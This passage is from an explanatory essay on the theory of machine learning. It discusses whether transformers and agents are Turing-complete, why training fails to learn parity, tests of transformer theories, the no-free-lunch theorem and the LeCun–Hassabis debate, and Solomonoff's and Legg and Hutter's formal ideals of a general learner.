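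For a two-layer network, (ln n)/n is about 0.007 at a thousand tokens and 0.000014 at a million. But changing one digit changes the correct answer just as much in a long sum as in a short one. So if the right token has to outscore the others by some fixed margin, the transformer must fail once the sums are long enough. Qiao and colleagues also show, without requiring a margin, that a trained transformer has zero probability of being right at all lengths, but only under certain assumptions about training and the number of ways to write out a solution. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be universal without these assumptions.

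For a network of 32 layers, the expression (ln n)^31/n keeps rising until n reaches about 29 trillion tokens, so the bound takes effect only at lengths too great to limit a deep model in practice. The proof also assumes that attention scores stay within fixed limits. But in the construction by Jiang and colleagues, they grow with the logarithm of the length, which lets one important token keep its share of attention as the number of other tokens grows.

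Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent built from finite-precision transformers, with a memory that can grow without limit, is Turing-complete. In each round, one transformer determines whether to continue and another carries out a single step of the computation, while simple tools fetch the input for that step from memory and write the result back. With a suitable prompt, the same transformer can do both jobs.

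They tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations, using three open-weight models that were well behind the best of 2026. On the longest problems, working as an agent raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points over answering in one go. One of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, made 126 mathematical mistakes as an agent, down from 341, but 90 of its answers were cut off or in the wrong format, up from 11. On short problems, the agents were sometimes no better. The experiment is some evidence that short steps make a model more reliable, but it has little to do with universality, which concerns inputs of every length.

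### Where the memory is

The two results are about different systems, so they don't contradict each other. The network that Lewandowski and colleagues describe is more like the agent than like the single transformer.

| | Language model as a Lag system | Single transformer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Weights, prompt and a window of two symbols | Weights and number of digits | Weights, number of digits and tools |
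| What one pass reads | The prompt and two symbols | The input and everything written so far | What the tools have taken from memory |
| Where the memory is | In a string outside the network | In the text that attention has to search | In a separate store |
| What moves the reading window | A loop, one symbol at a time | Nothing, since attention covers the whole text | The tools |

As a Lag system, the network processes one of the same 1,857 pairs at each step, however long the string becomes. Because each input is short, the relevant information doesn't get diluted, and a fixed number of digits is enough. The single transformer has to locate that information in a text that keeps growing.

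Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the literature has confused matters of this kind. Most earlier proofs, including the one by Pérez and colleagues, let the window or the number of digits grow with the text. They therefore describe a series of ever larger transformers, one for each length, and not a single universal one. For a transformer with a fixed window, everything depends on what happens when the text no longer fits:

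- If the model replaces the older text with a summary, as some coding assistants do, the system has only a constant amount of memory. It cannot even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same.
- If the model reads from the start of the text and adds one token at the end for each one it leaves behind, the system has memory in proportion to its input.
- If the model can sometimes add two tokens, or can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing-complete.

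The finite memory in the first case is less of a limitation than it sounds, because a laptop's memory is finite too. A system with a window of a million tokens can be in an enormous number of states. A coding assistant that saves notes in files also has an external memory. If it can run programs as well, it is universal whatever network it contains, as Cui and colleagues point out, because the computer that runs the programs is universal.

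Schuurmans and colleagues called their language model "unaided", but a loop outside the network has to keep the string and move the window, so one can question whether the network alone is universal. I would not make too much of this, since the loop only copies and deletes, and Turing's table of rules also needs its tape to be universal.

### What training adds

If small random networks of three different designs can be universal, universality cannot explain why a trained model is more capable than an untrained one, or why one trained model is better than another. Lewandowski and colleagues agree that training must add something else. They call it programmability, which is how easily a user can find a prompt that makes the model do what the user wants. Users can instruct a trained model in English, but a random one needs a specially constructed code.

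They conclude that when a language model fails at planning or logic, one can in principle blame the prompt, because some prompt exists for every computable behaviour. This is true, but it excuses the model too easily, because that prompt may have to contain the entire algorithm. To make a random network translate French this way, somebody would have to write a translation program, encode it on the string, and wait while the head moved slowly along the tape. A trained model can translate a page in response to a short request because its weights already contain what the program would have to supply. If we call that programmability, the word covers most of what people mean by capability.

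Zhong and Andreas measured some of the difference using simple children's stories. A random transformer with about 10 million adjustable numbers in its codes learned to write mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense. On average, its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely ones. The figure was about four for the best fully trained networks, and a fully trained network with only 0.7 million adjustable numbers did roughly as well as the random one. Training the weights inside the network evidently does something that better input and output codes do not. But training does not always succeed, even on tasks that the architecture can compute.

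## If a network can compute a task, can it learn the task?

Computer scientists distinguish what an architecture can express from what a training method can learn. N_θ(x) denotes the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and f denotes the function the network is supposed to compute.

- Expressivity: for every f in some class of functions, there is a θ such that N_θ(x) = f(x) for all x.
- Learnability: one training procedure, given m examples of any f in the class, finds with high probability a θ such that N_θ(x) = f(x) for nearly all new x. Both m and the computing time must stay feasible, which usually means that they grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

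To prove that a network can compute a function f, a researcher may look at f and choose the weights by hand, but a training procedure must find them from examples alone. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) points out that without this restriction, whether a network can learn f would be a trivial question, because training could start from a network that already computes f.

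Learning can fail because the network is too small to represent f, because there are too few examples to identify it, or because training does not find the right weights. Abbe and Sandon explain that theory has largely dealt with the first two problems. A network whose size is about the square of T can reproduce any computation of T steps, and the number of examples it needs grows only as a fixed power of its size. Ordinary training, however, is not guaranteed to find the right weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each either on or off. Deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked on every set would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. But this result concerns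 the worst case, and engineers routinely train networks billions of times larger on ordinary data.

The best-known theorem about expressivity, the universal approximation theorem of 1989, says that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe ChatGPT, which appeared 33 years later, as the "definitive proof of that potential". But the theorem was just as true in 1989, so it can't explain what changed in between. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument that such theorems imply general AI, and they seem right to do so. They also hold that general AI is mathematically impossible, a much stronger claim that doesn't follow from the theorems' failure to guarantee it.

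### A simple rule that training cannot find

Suppose someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a 100-bit string. Each example is a random 100-bit string, labeled 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. This function, called the parity of the chosen bits, takes one line of code to compute once you know the positions, and a network with a single hidden layer of 101 units can compute it for any choice of positions. But there are 2^100 possible choices, or about 10^30.

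Solving simultaneous equations, as in school algebra, quickly finds the right set of positions. With three positions, let s1, s2 and s3 each be 1 if the corresponding position is chosen and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 = 0.

| Example | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s1 + s2 = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s2 + s3 = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s1 + s2 + s3 = 0 |

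Adding the first equation to the third leaves s3 = 1. The second equation then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1, so the secret positions are the first and the third. This procedure is called Gaussian elimination. With 100 positions, it needs 100 equations, none of which follows from the others, and 110 random examples provide them more than 99.9% of the time. Solving them takes about a million simple operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. But every label must be correct, because a single wrong one can make the answer wrong. Researchers believe that no fast method exists when even a small share of the labels is wrong.

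Most learning methods instead use the examples only through averages, such as how often a certain guess agrees with the label. Computer scientists call them statistical-query learners. These averages are useless for learning parity. Suppose the secret subset has 50 positions and a learner has correctly guessed 49 of them. Its answer is wrong whenever the missing bit is 1, which is half the time, so it does no better than chance. The same is true of every other wrong guess, so the learner gets no sign that it is close.

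Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that such learners need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of bits. They can't do much better than try every subset of the right size, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). A learner that knows the size of the secret subset has only 161,700 candidates if the subset contains three of the 100 positions, but about 10^29 if it contains 50. Gaussian elimination avoids the search because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging them.

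Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the error. So it too depends on averages, and it tolerates small errors in them. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that this tolerance is why limits on statistical-query learners also apply to gradient descent.

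Kearns's theorem still leaves a gap, because it shows only that every method fails on some parity or other. In practice, training also fails on one particular parity that everybody knows, the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that this is no accident, at least for networks with one hidden layer, random initial weights and a little random noise in each update. They calculated how strongly the on-off pattern of a random hidden unit correlates with the parity of k bits, since the gradient depends on this correlation. On average, its square is less than

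6 × e^(−k/4)

For 100 bits this is about 8 × 10^−11, so a typical correlation is at most about one part in 100,000. Distinguishing it from chance would take roughly ten billion examples, and the bound gets twelve times smaller with every ten additional bits. With so weak a signal, the weights change almost at random. The full theorem about training has looser constants, so for a million updates, with initial weights and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only to parities of about 2,200 bits or more. In experiments, though, training fails on far shorter parities.

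Gradient descent can learn parity from a different starting point. Abbe and Sandon proved that if it updates the weights after every single example, it can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn. The initial network must be specially built so that its weights in effect form a computer that runs the other algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, and the updates feed in the data. The result no longer holds if each update averages over a large batch of examples and contains a little noise. This universality theorem for learning has the same weakness as the ones for computing, because somebody has to put the right algorithm into the network first.

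### A universal learner that is too slow to use

In theory, there is a method that needs nobody to supply the algorithm. The mathematician Leonid Levin described it in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check. Levin search tries all programs, but gives short ones more time. In round i it runs every program of l bits, for every l up to i, for 2^(i−l) steps, and checks whatever comes out. In round 10, for example, a program of four bits gets 64 steps and one of nine bits gets two. With a suitable way of coding programs, the whole round takes no more than about 2^i steps. If some program of l bits finds the answer in t steps, its turn comes by about round l + log₂ t, and the search has then used roughly

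2^l × t

steps, apart from the time for checking. To learn from examples, one can let each program propose a rule and check the rule on examples that the program has not seen.

The factor 2^l does not depend on the size of the problem, so as problems grow, Levin search slows down no faster than the best program for them, even though nobody has to know that program in advance. But for a program of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, the factor is around 10^30, so the search would take an ordinary computer trillions of years even if the program needed only one step.

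Suppose a program for Gaussian elimination is 1,000 bits long. Levin search is then faster than trying every subset only when the secret positions lie among more than about 1,030 bits, and at that size neither method could finish in practice.

Practical learners are fast because they give up this generality. Each has an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the training method. Nobody can yet determine from these which tasks the network will learn.

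### Seven theories of transformers

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested how well theory predicts what a transformer will learn. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, they derived predictions from seven theories for 19 tasks and then trained transformers on those tasks. The tasks included majority (are at least half of the bits 1?), parity, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, and checking whether a path connects two points in a network of links. All the theories concern a single pass, without written intermediate steps, and only the last one in the table is about learning.

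In the main experiment, four-layer transformers started from random weights, and each trained on inputs of a single size between 8 and 256. The number of distinct examples ranged from 256 to 65,536, but every run made 2,048 updates with 256 examples each. Each combination was repeated with five random starting points, for a total of 5,100 runs. A task counted as easy if at least one run at the largest size scored 90% on new examples, on a scale where guessing scored zero for most tasks. Eight tasks were easy by this standard and 11 were hard.

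| Theory | What it takes a transformer to be | Correct when it predicted "hard" | Correct when it predicted "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | A device that tracks the order of symbols but cannot count in cycles | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | A circuit of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | The same, with gates that can take a majority | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier symbols of a given kind | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
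| MPC | Many small machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | A reader that can carry little information from earlier text to later text | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity | A learner that struggles if changing single bits often changes the answer | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Predictions that a task would be hard were right 34 times out of 40, but predictions that a task would be easy were right only 47 times out of 83. Part of the difference arises because most of the chosen tasks turned out to be hard. Predicting that every task would be hard would have been right 11 times, once more than the TC0 or MPC predictions.

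There is also a logical reason for it. If no setting of the weights computes a task, no training method can find one, so a true limit on expressivity is also a limit on learning. But a prediction that a task will be easy usually relies on a solution that a researcher designed by hand, and training may never find that solution. A prediction of ease based on TC0 has even less support, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what a single pass can compute, and the theory simply doesn't rule out the tasks within it.

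The six mistaken predictions of difficulty came from theories that leave out something real transformers can do. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO let attention pick out individual tokens but not average over many, and all three wrongly predicted that majority would be hard. C-RASP can average but can't look things up by their content, so it wrongly ruled out the task of finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reporting the symbol after it. Small transformers learned this task at every size. When they had to do the lookup twice, they succeeded only on inputs of eight symbols, and when they had to do it three times, they always failed. All the theories except C-RASP had predicted that these versions would be easy too.

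Transformers also failed on parity, as four of the theories had predicted. Three of the four based this prediction on expressivity, but the training results suggest that the cause was optimisation. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and with the largest training set, each network was trained on each string about 2,000 times. It had around three million weights, more than enough to store all 256 answers. Yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs. A network that can store the answers but doesn't fit them has an optimisation problem. All the runs were short and used the same learning rate, so another training recipe might do better on eight bits, but that would confirm that the problem was optimisation.

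Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's 2024 sensitivity theory offers a more plausible explanation. Flipping any one of 100 bits changes their parity, whereas on average only about eight of the 100 bits would change the majority if flipped. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer that computes such a sensitive function is also sensitive to small changes in its weights, so the settings that work are isolated points that training is likely to miss. Some networks did learn parity over only two or three fixed positions, which fits the much smaller number of subsets to search. Even then, at each input size of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

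Another task shows how much learning can depend on feedback. The network reads a list of links between points and must determine whether a given link is on it. Small transformers failed when they received only the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every link as a match or not, and the networks learned the task at every size but one. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much each contributed, but the architecture could clearly do the task all along. Similar feedback would make the secret parity easy to learn. If the network received the running result after every bit, it could check one position at a time, answering 100 small questions instead of making one choice among 10^30.

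In a second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 32 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 256. One task was to match a single type of bracket nested to any depth. Researchers already knew that counting the open brackets solves this task at all lengths. The team tried 27 combinations of network size and method of marking positions, training five networks from different starting points for each. In one combination, one of the five networks succeeded at every length, so training can find the solution but rarely does.

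Large language models showed yet another pattern. With reasoning switched off, the five models tested, all well behind the best models of late 2026, reliably solved only two kinds of task at the largest size. One was the list of links, which the small transformers had failed to learn. The five models did not reliably solve majority, even though the small transformers had mastered it. When GPT-5 could write out intermediate steps, it solved most of the tasks. The theories describe one architecture, but what a model has learned also depends on its data and training.

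### Is human-level cognition too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no feasible method can learn human-level cognition from data. The paper accepts that cognition is a kind of computation, but disputes that engineers can therefore reproduce it. It offers a mathematical proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can collect any number of error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The method must find a program, within some limit on length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would, and it doesn't have to succeed every time.

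The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The problem supplies random examples with yes-or-no labels and guarantees that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, one could feed it these examples as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, the first case would hold, and if repeated attempts failed, the second almost certainly would. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future can only be a "decoy", which will seem human until someone tests it strictly.

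Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the examples are introduced as human behaviour, but the proof allows them to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on other sources. The proof works just as well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "whether a picture is darker than average grey", a rule that a computer learns easily. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves almost always obey the rules.

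This objection seems decisive against the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method learns every function that a short, fast program can compute, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s, as Guerzhoy notes. Cryptographic functions are probably examples of what fast methods can't learn, but parity without errors is not, since Gaussian elimination learns it. The low standard in the theorem also works against the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw from it. They define chance as the share of all possible outputs that would be human-like in a given situation. For a typed question that share is tiny, because almost every string of characters is nonsense, and current language models do vastly better. The theorem could be defended as a claim about what happens as situations grow more complex without limit, but it would then leave open the level of complexity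 at which the failures begin, and people don't handle unlimited complexity either.

Guerzhoy considers whether one could repair the proof by focusing on human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pencil and paper, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No learner could predict the result without the key, but neither could another person, so a system can be human-like without this ability. If the data include the written steps as well as the result, the algorithm may become easy to learn, as with the running parity.

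Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level cognition is learnable. Showing this would require a description of how human behaviour is distributed, which nobody has, and a learner whose bias suits that distribution. No learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but convolutional networks learned to recognise photographs because their design suits the structure of images. A repaired proof would have to show that no feasible learner has a bias that suits human behaviour in the same way.

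## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out a general learner?

No learner can be good at every possible problem. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a strong version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem, for supervised learning (learning from labeled examples). Averaged over all possible ways of labeling things 0 or 1, every learner is right about exactly half of the things it has not seen. But the average gives every labeling equal weight, and almost all labelings have no pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner that is good at the problems people actually have.

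### Sixteen labelings

Suppose a function f gives each of a finite number of inputs the label 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of some of them. For any unseen input x, the theorem says that

share of all functions f for which the learner's answer at x equals f(x) = 1/2

The two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 show why. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to label each string 0 or 1. Suppose the learner sees the labels of 00, 01 and 10 and has to predict the label of 11. If the three labels are all 0, two of the 16 labelings fit, one with 11 labeled 0 and one with it labeled 1. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is right in one case and wrong in the other. This holds for each of the eight possible sets of three labels, so any learner is right for eight of the 16 labelings. The same proof works for more inputs, because every function has another that differs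 from it only at the input being predicted.

Weighting all sequences equally is a drastic assumption. In an example from *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024), a learner sees a million 1s in a row and has to guess the next digit. If all sequences are equally likely, 0 is as good a guess as 1.

The tie breaks if simpler labelings are more likely. One can write each of the 16 labelings as the shortest possible formula with AND, OR and NOT, and count how many times input bits appear in it. The count is zero for "always 0", one for "the first bit", and two for "both bits are 1". It is four for "the bits differ", whose shortest formula is "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". A labeling with a count of zero gets a weight of 16, and the weight halves each time the count rises by one.

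| Labels of 00, 01, 10 | If 11 is 0 (weight) | If 11 is 1 (weight) | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 (16) | both bits are 1 (4) | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | first but not second (4) | first bit (8) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | second but not first (4) | second bit (8) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | bits differ (1) | at least one 1 (4) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | no 1s (4) | bits are equal (1) | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | not the second bit (8) | first or not second (4) | 0 |
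| 1, 1, 0 | not the first bit (8) | second or not first (4) | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | not both (4) | always 1 (16) | 1 |

The weights add up to 98, and the better guesses account for 72 of that total. A learner that prefers the simpler labeling is therefore right 73% of the time, and one with the opposite preference is right 27% of the time. With equal weights, both would be right 50% of the time.

Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that doesn't involve averages. For every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly and that another learner would do perfectly. This matters only if someone wants that task done.

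### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the theorem does tell us something about minds. In the podcast that started his dispute with Demis Hassabis in December 2025, he called general intelligence "complete BS". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. For example, he said we "suck" at chess because we lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what a cat does.

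Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he accepted that finite systems have to specialise because of the no-free-lunch theorem, then appealed to Turing machines. He also said that Magnus Carlsen, with finite memory and limited time for each move, may not play chess perfectly, but that it is amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

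LeCun and Hassabis are both right about chess, because LeCun compares human play with the best possible play, while Hassabis is impressed by the range of things people do. A program can beat Carlsen at chess, but it has not invented a game. However, people invented chess for people to play, so it should suit the human mind better than a randomly chosen problem, and machines still beat people at it.

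LeCun then conceded that a person with enough pens and paper is Turing-complete, but said that the brain is hopelessly inefficient at most computations. Someone could, for instance, carry out a chess program's instructions by hand. If the program examines a million positions a second and the person examines one a minute, the person would need almost two years to do one second of the program's work. Turing-completeness is therefore no longer in dispute. The remaining disagreement is about how many problems a brain can handle with the resources it has.

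### Counting the functions of a million bits

LeCun's answer is a calculation. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns, a number with about 301,000 digits. A yes-or-no task, such as telling whether there is a cat in the picture, gives each pattern a 0 or a 1. The number of possible tasks is therefore

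2^(2^1,000,000)

just as there were 2^(2^2) = 16 labelings of the two-bit strings. LeCun allowed the brain 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and 32 bits to describe each of them. This comes to 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so even if every setting of the synapses performed a different task, brains could perform at most

2^(3.2 × 10^15)

tasks. The exponent here has 16 digits, while the exponent in the first number has about 301,000. The share of tasks that a brain could perform is so small that LeCun considers us ridiculously specialised.

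The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical system. A memory that can store any function of n bits needs 2^n bits, one for each possible input. The brain in LeCun's argument reaches its limit at 51 input bits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, the universe would reach its limit at 265, fewer than the 289 pixels in a 17-by-17 black-and-white image. Since nothing could be general in this sense, the count can't show that humans are specialised compared with some other mind, and this sense of "general" is a poor one to argue about.

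LeCun's count is also compatible with Turing-completeness. A universal machine can compute any one of these functions, but for almost all of them the shortest program is about as long as the complete table of answers. LeCun assumes a limit on the program's length, while Hassabis removes that limit by assuming "enough memory".

Nobody would want most of the functions, because they assign labels without any pattern. Changing one pixel in a picture of a cat would change the answer about half the time. LeCun knows this but draws a different conclusion. In an earlier version of the argument, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said that we feel general because we can't imagine the tasks outside our comprehension.

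In the same interview, LeCun gave a better example, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain still receives the same information, and a computer that knew the order could restore the picture. But LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because nerve cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and points that are close together in the world would now arrive far apart. This is a thought experiment, but the same effect can be demonstrated in artificial networks. A convolutional network performs much worse when the pixels are scrambled, because scrambling breaks up the small patterns it relies on. A network that connects every pixel to every unit does equally well with or without the scrambling, but on ordinary photographs it is usually worse than the convolutional one. Specialisation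 here means a bias that helps with one kind of input and hurts with another.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun cites the no-free-lunch theorems to support the claim that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He is right if we count all possible tasks, and extending the argument about twins shows how small the number is. Suppose that 100 inputs are unseen. Across all possible labelings of them, the number a learner gets right is distributed like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, so it gets 75 or more right on about one task in 3.5 million. This is as true of the best learner in the world as of one that always answers 0. The two differ only in which tasks they are good at, so a learner's usefulness depends on whether those are the tasks we have.

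### Are real problems simple?

Goldblum and colleagues think that they mostly are. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the string x. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. At most a share of 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 20, that is about one string in 500,000.

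An average over all datasets is therefore an average over noise, and Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own that makes this explicit. Suppose a dataset has n random labels from two classes, and a model's complete description takes K bits. If we use the model's predictions to store the labels in as little space as possible, then apart from some small terms we almost certainly still need at least

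1 − K/n

bits per label. Blind guessing needs 1. So a model that takes a million bits to describe can save at most about a thousandth of a bit per label on a billion random labels.

Real data, by contrast, are often compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, the same program reduced it only to 837 megabytes. They also compressed the labels of several datasets by storing a trained network along with corrections for its errors. For most of the datasets, this took much less space than a plain list of the labels.

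In the most interesting test, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on unrelated subjects, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column. They trained a convolutional network on these pictures. The network predicted the labels well, even though its design is poorly suited to tables, where neighbouring columns have no special relation to each other. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far the trained network could be compressed nearly accounted for its accuracy on new rows. So even an architecture built for photographs has a bias that is useful elsewhere. But the test compared the network with guessing, and a method designed for tables might have done better.

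Goldblum and colleagues tested whether networks prefer simplicity even before training. They started with a trained language model, GPT-3, and number sequences that come from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. But GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they then had versions of GPT-2 with random weights generate strings of 100 binary symbols. They measured the complexity of each string as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

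| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

With 100,000 strings from each source, the difference between the untrained networks and coin tosses is certainly real, but it is tiny, about a third of a symbol out of 98. Nearly all of the preference for simple strings in this test came from training. An untrained network may still have a stronger bias in which solutions it finds most easily once training starts, but this test doesn't measure that.

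Another reason for caution is that people choose which datasets to collect, and they rarely collect data they expect to be noise. The experiments therefore can't show that the world in general is simple. This hardly matters in practice, because people also choose the tasks they give to AI.

The more serious reason is that having a short program isn't enough to make a function learnable, as parity and cryptographic functions show. Goldblum and colleagues themselves point out that a transformer's limited computation per input rules out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. A learner needs problems that are simple in the sense that matches its inductive bias, and Kolmogorov complexity is only a rough measure of that simplicity.

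### One learner or a collection of specialists

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a machine can choose the right method for each problem, though people often conclude from the theorem that this takes an expert. The machine can train many models, test each on examples kept out of training, and select the one with the lowest error. With enough candidates, a bad model might pass by luck, but the number of test examples needed to guard against this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 20,000 test examples and 100 million models, there is a probability of over 99% that the selected model's error on new data will exceed its test error by less than 3.4 percentage points.

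Goldblum and colleagues also built a small example of a learner that adjusts itself. They combined the answers of GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, and ViT, a larger transformer for images. They trained the mixture with a penalty for relying on ViT, so that it would use ViT only where that helped.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (small dataset) | CIFAR-100 (small dataset) | ImageNet (large dataset) |
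|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Mixture | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The mixture matched the better network on two datasets and scored about three points below it on the other. This shows that one learner can cover cases that seem to need different ones. But the learner contains both specialists and needs the compute for both, so a defender of specialisation could also cite the result.

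### The ideal general learner

The weights in the table of 16 labelings are a miniature of an idea that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His predictor considers every program that a universal machine can run. It gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, and lets the others vote on what comes next. These weights are known as the Solomonoff prior. The total weight that they give to a string x is

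M(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of wrong predictions on any sequence that a program can generate, without advance information about what kind of sequence it is. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long. It contributes 2^(−1000) to M(x), however long x becomes, so M(x) never falls below that value. Each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability below one half, M(x) falls by more than half. This happens fewer than 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends.

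The predictor doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, since it does no better than any other method on random bits. It assumes only that some program generates the data, and the shorter that program is, the better the predictor does. No computer can run it, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything. Levin search avoids this problem by limiting the time for each program, but it is still far too slow to be practical.

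Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward, between 0 and 1, in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program thus counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter call this measure universal intelligence, which Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence.

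The formula and the table of 16 labelings both depend on the choice of programming language, or reference machine. If the language had a single symbol for "the bits differ" that counted as one mention, that labeling would have weight 8 instead of 1. A learner that saw the labels 0, 1 and 1 would then predict 0 for the last string instead of 1. The effect on Solomonoff's predictor is limited, because a program of some fixed length can translate between any two given languages. Changing the language adds at most that many bits to the guarantee, and this difference stops mattering with enough data.

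Legg and Hutter's measure depends heavily on the programming language used to describe the environments. Somebody could choose a language in which the shortest program simulates a world that rewards sitting still, and that world would dominate the sum. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective. A reasonable language would presumably give reasonable rankings, but deciding which languages are reasonable requires our own view of which problems matter. The mathematics defines exactly what generality could mean without providing a neutral scale for it.

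### Adaptability as the aim

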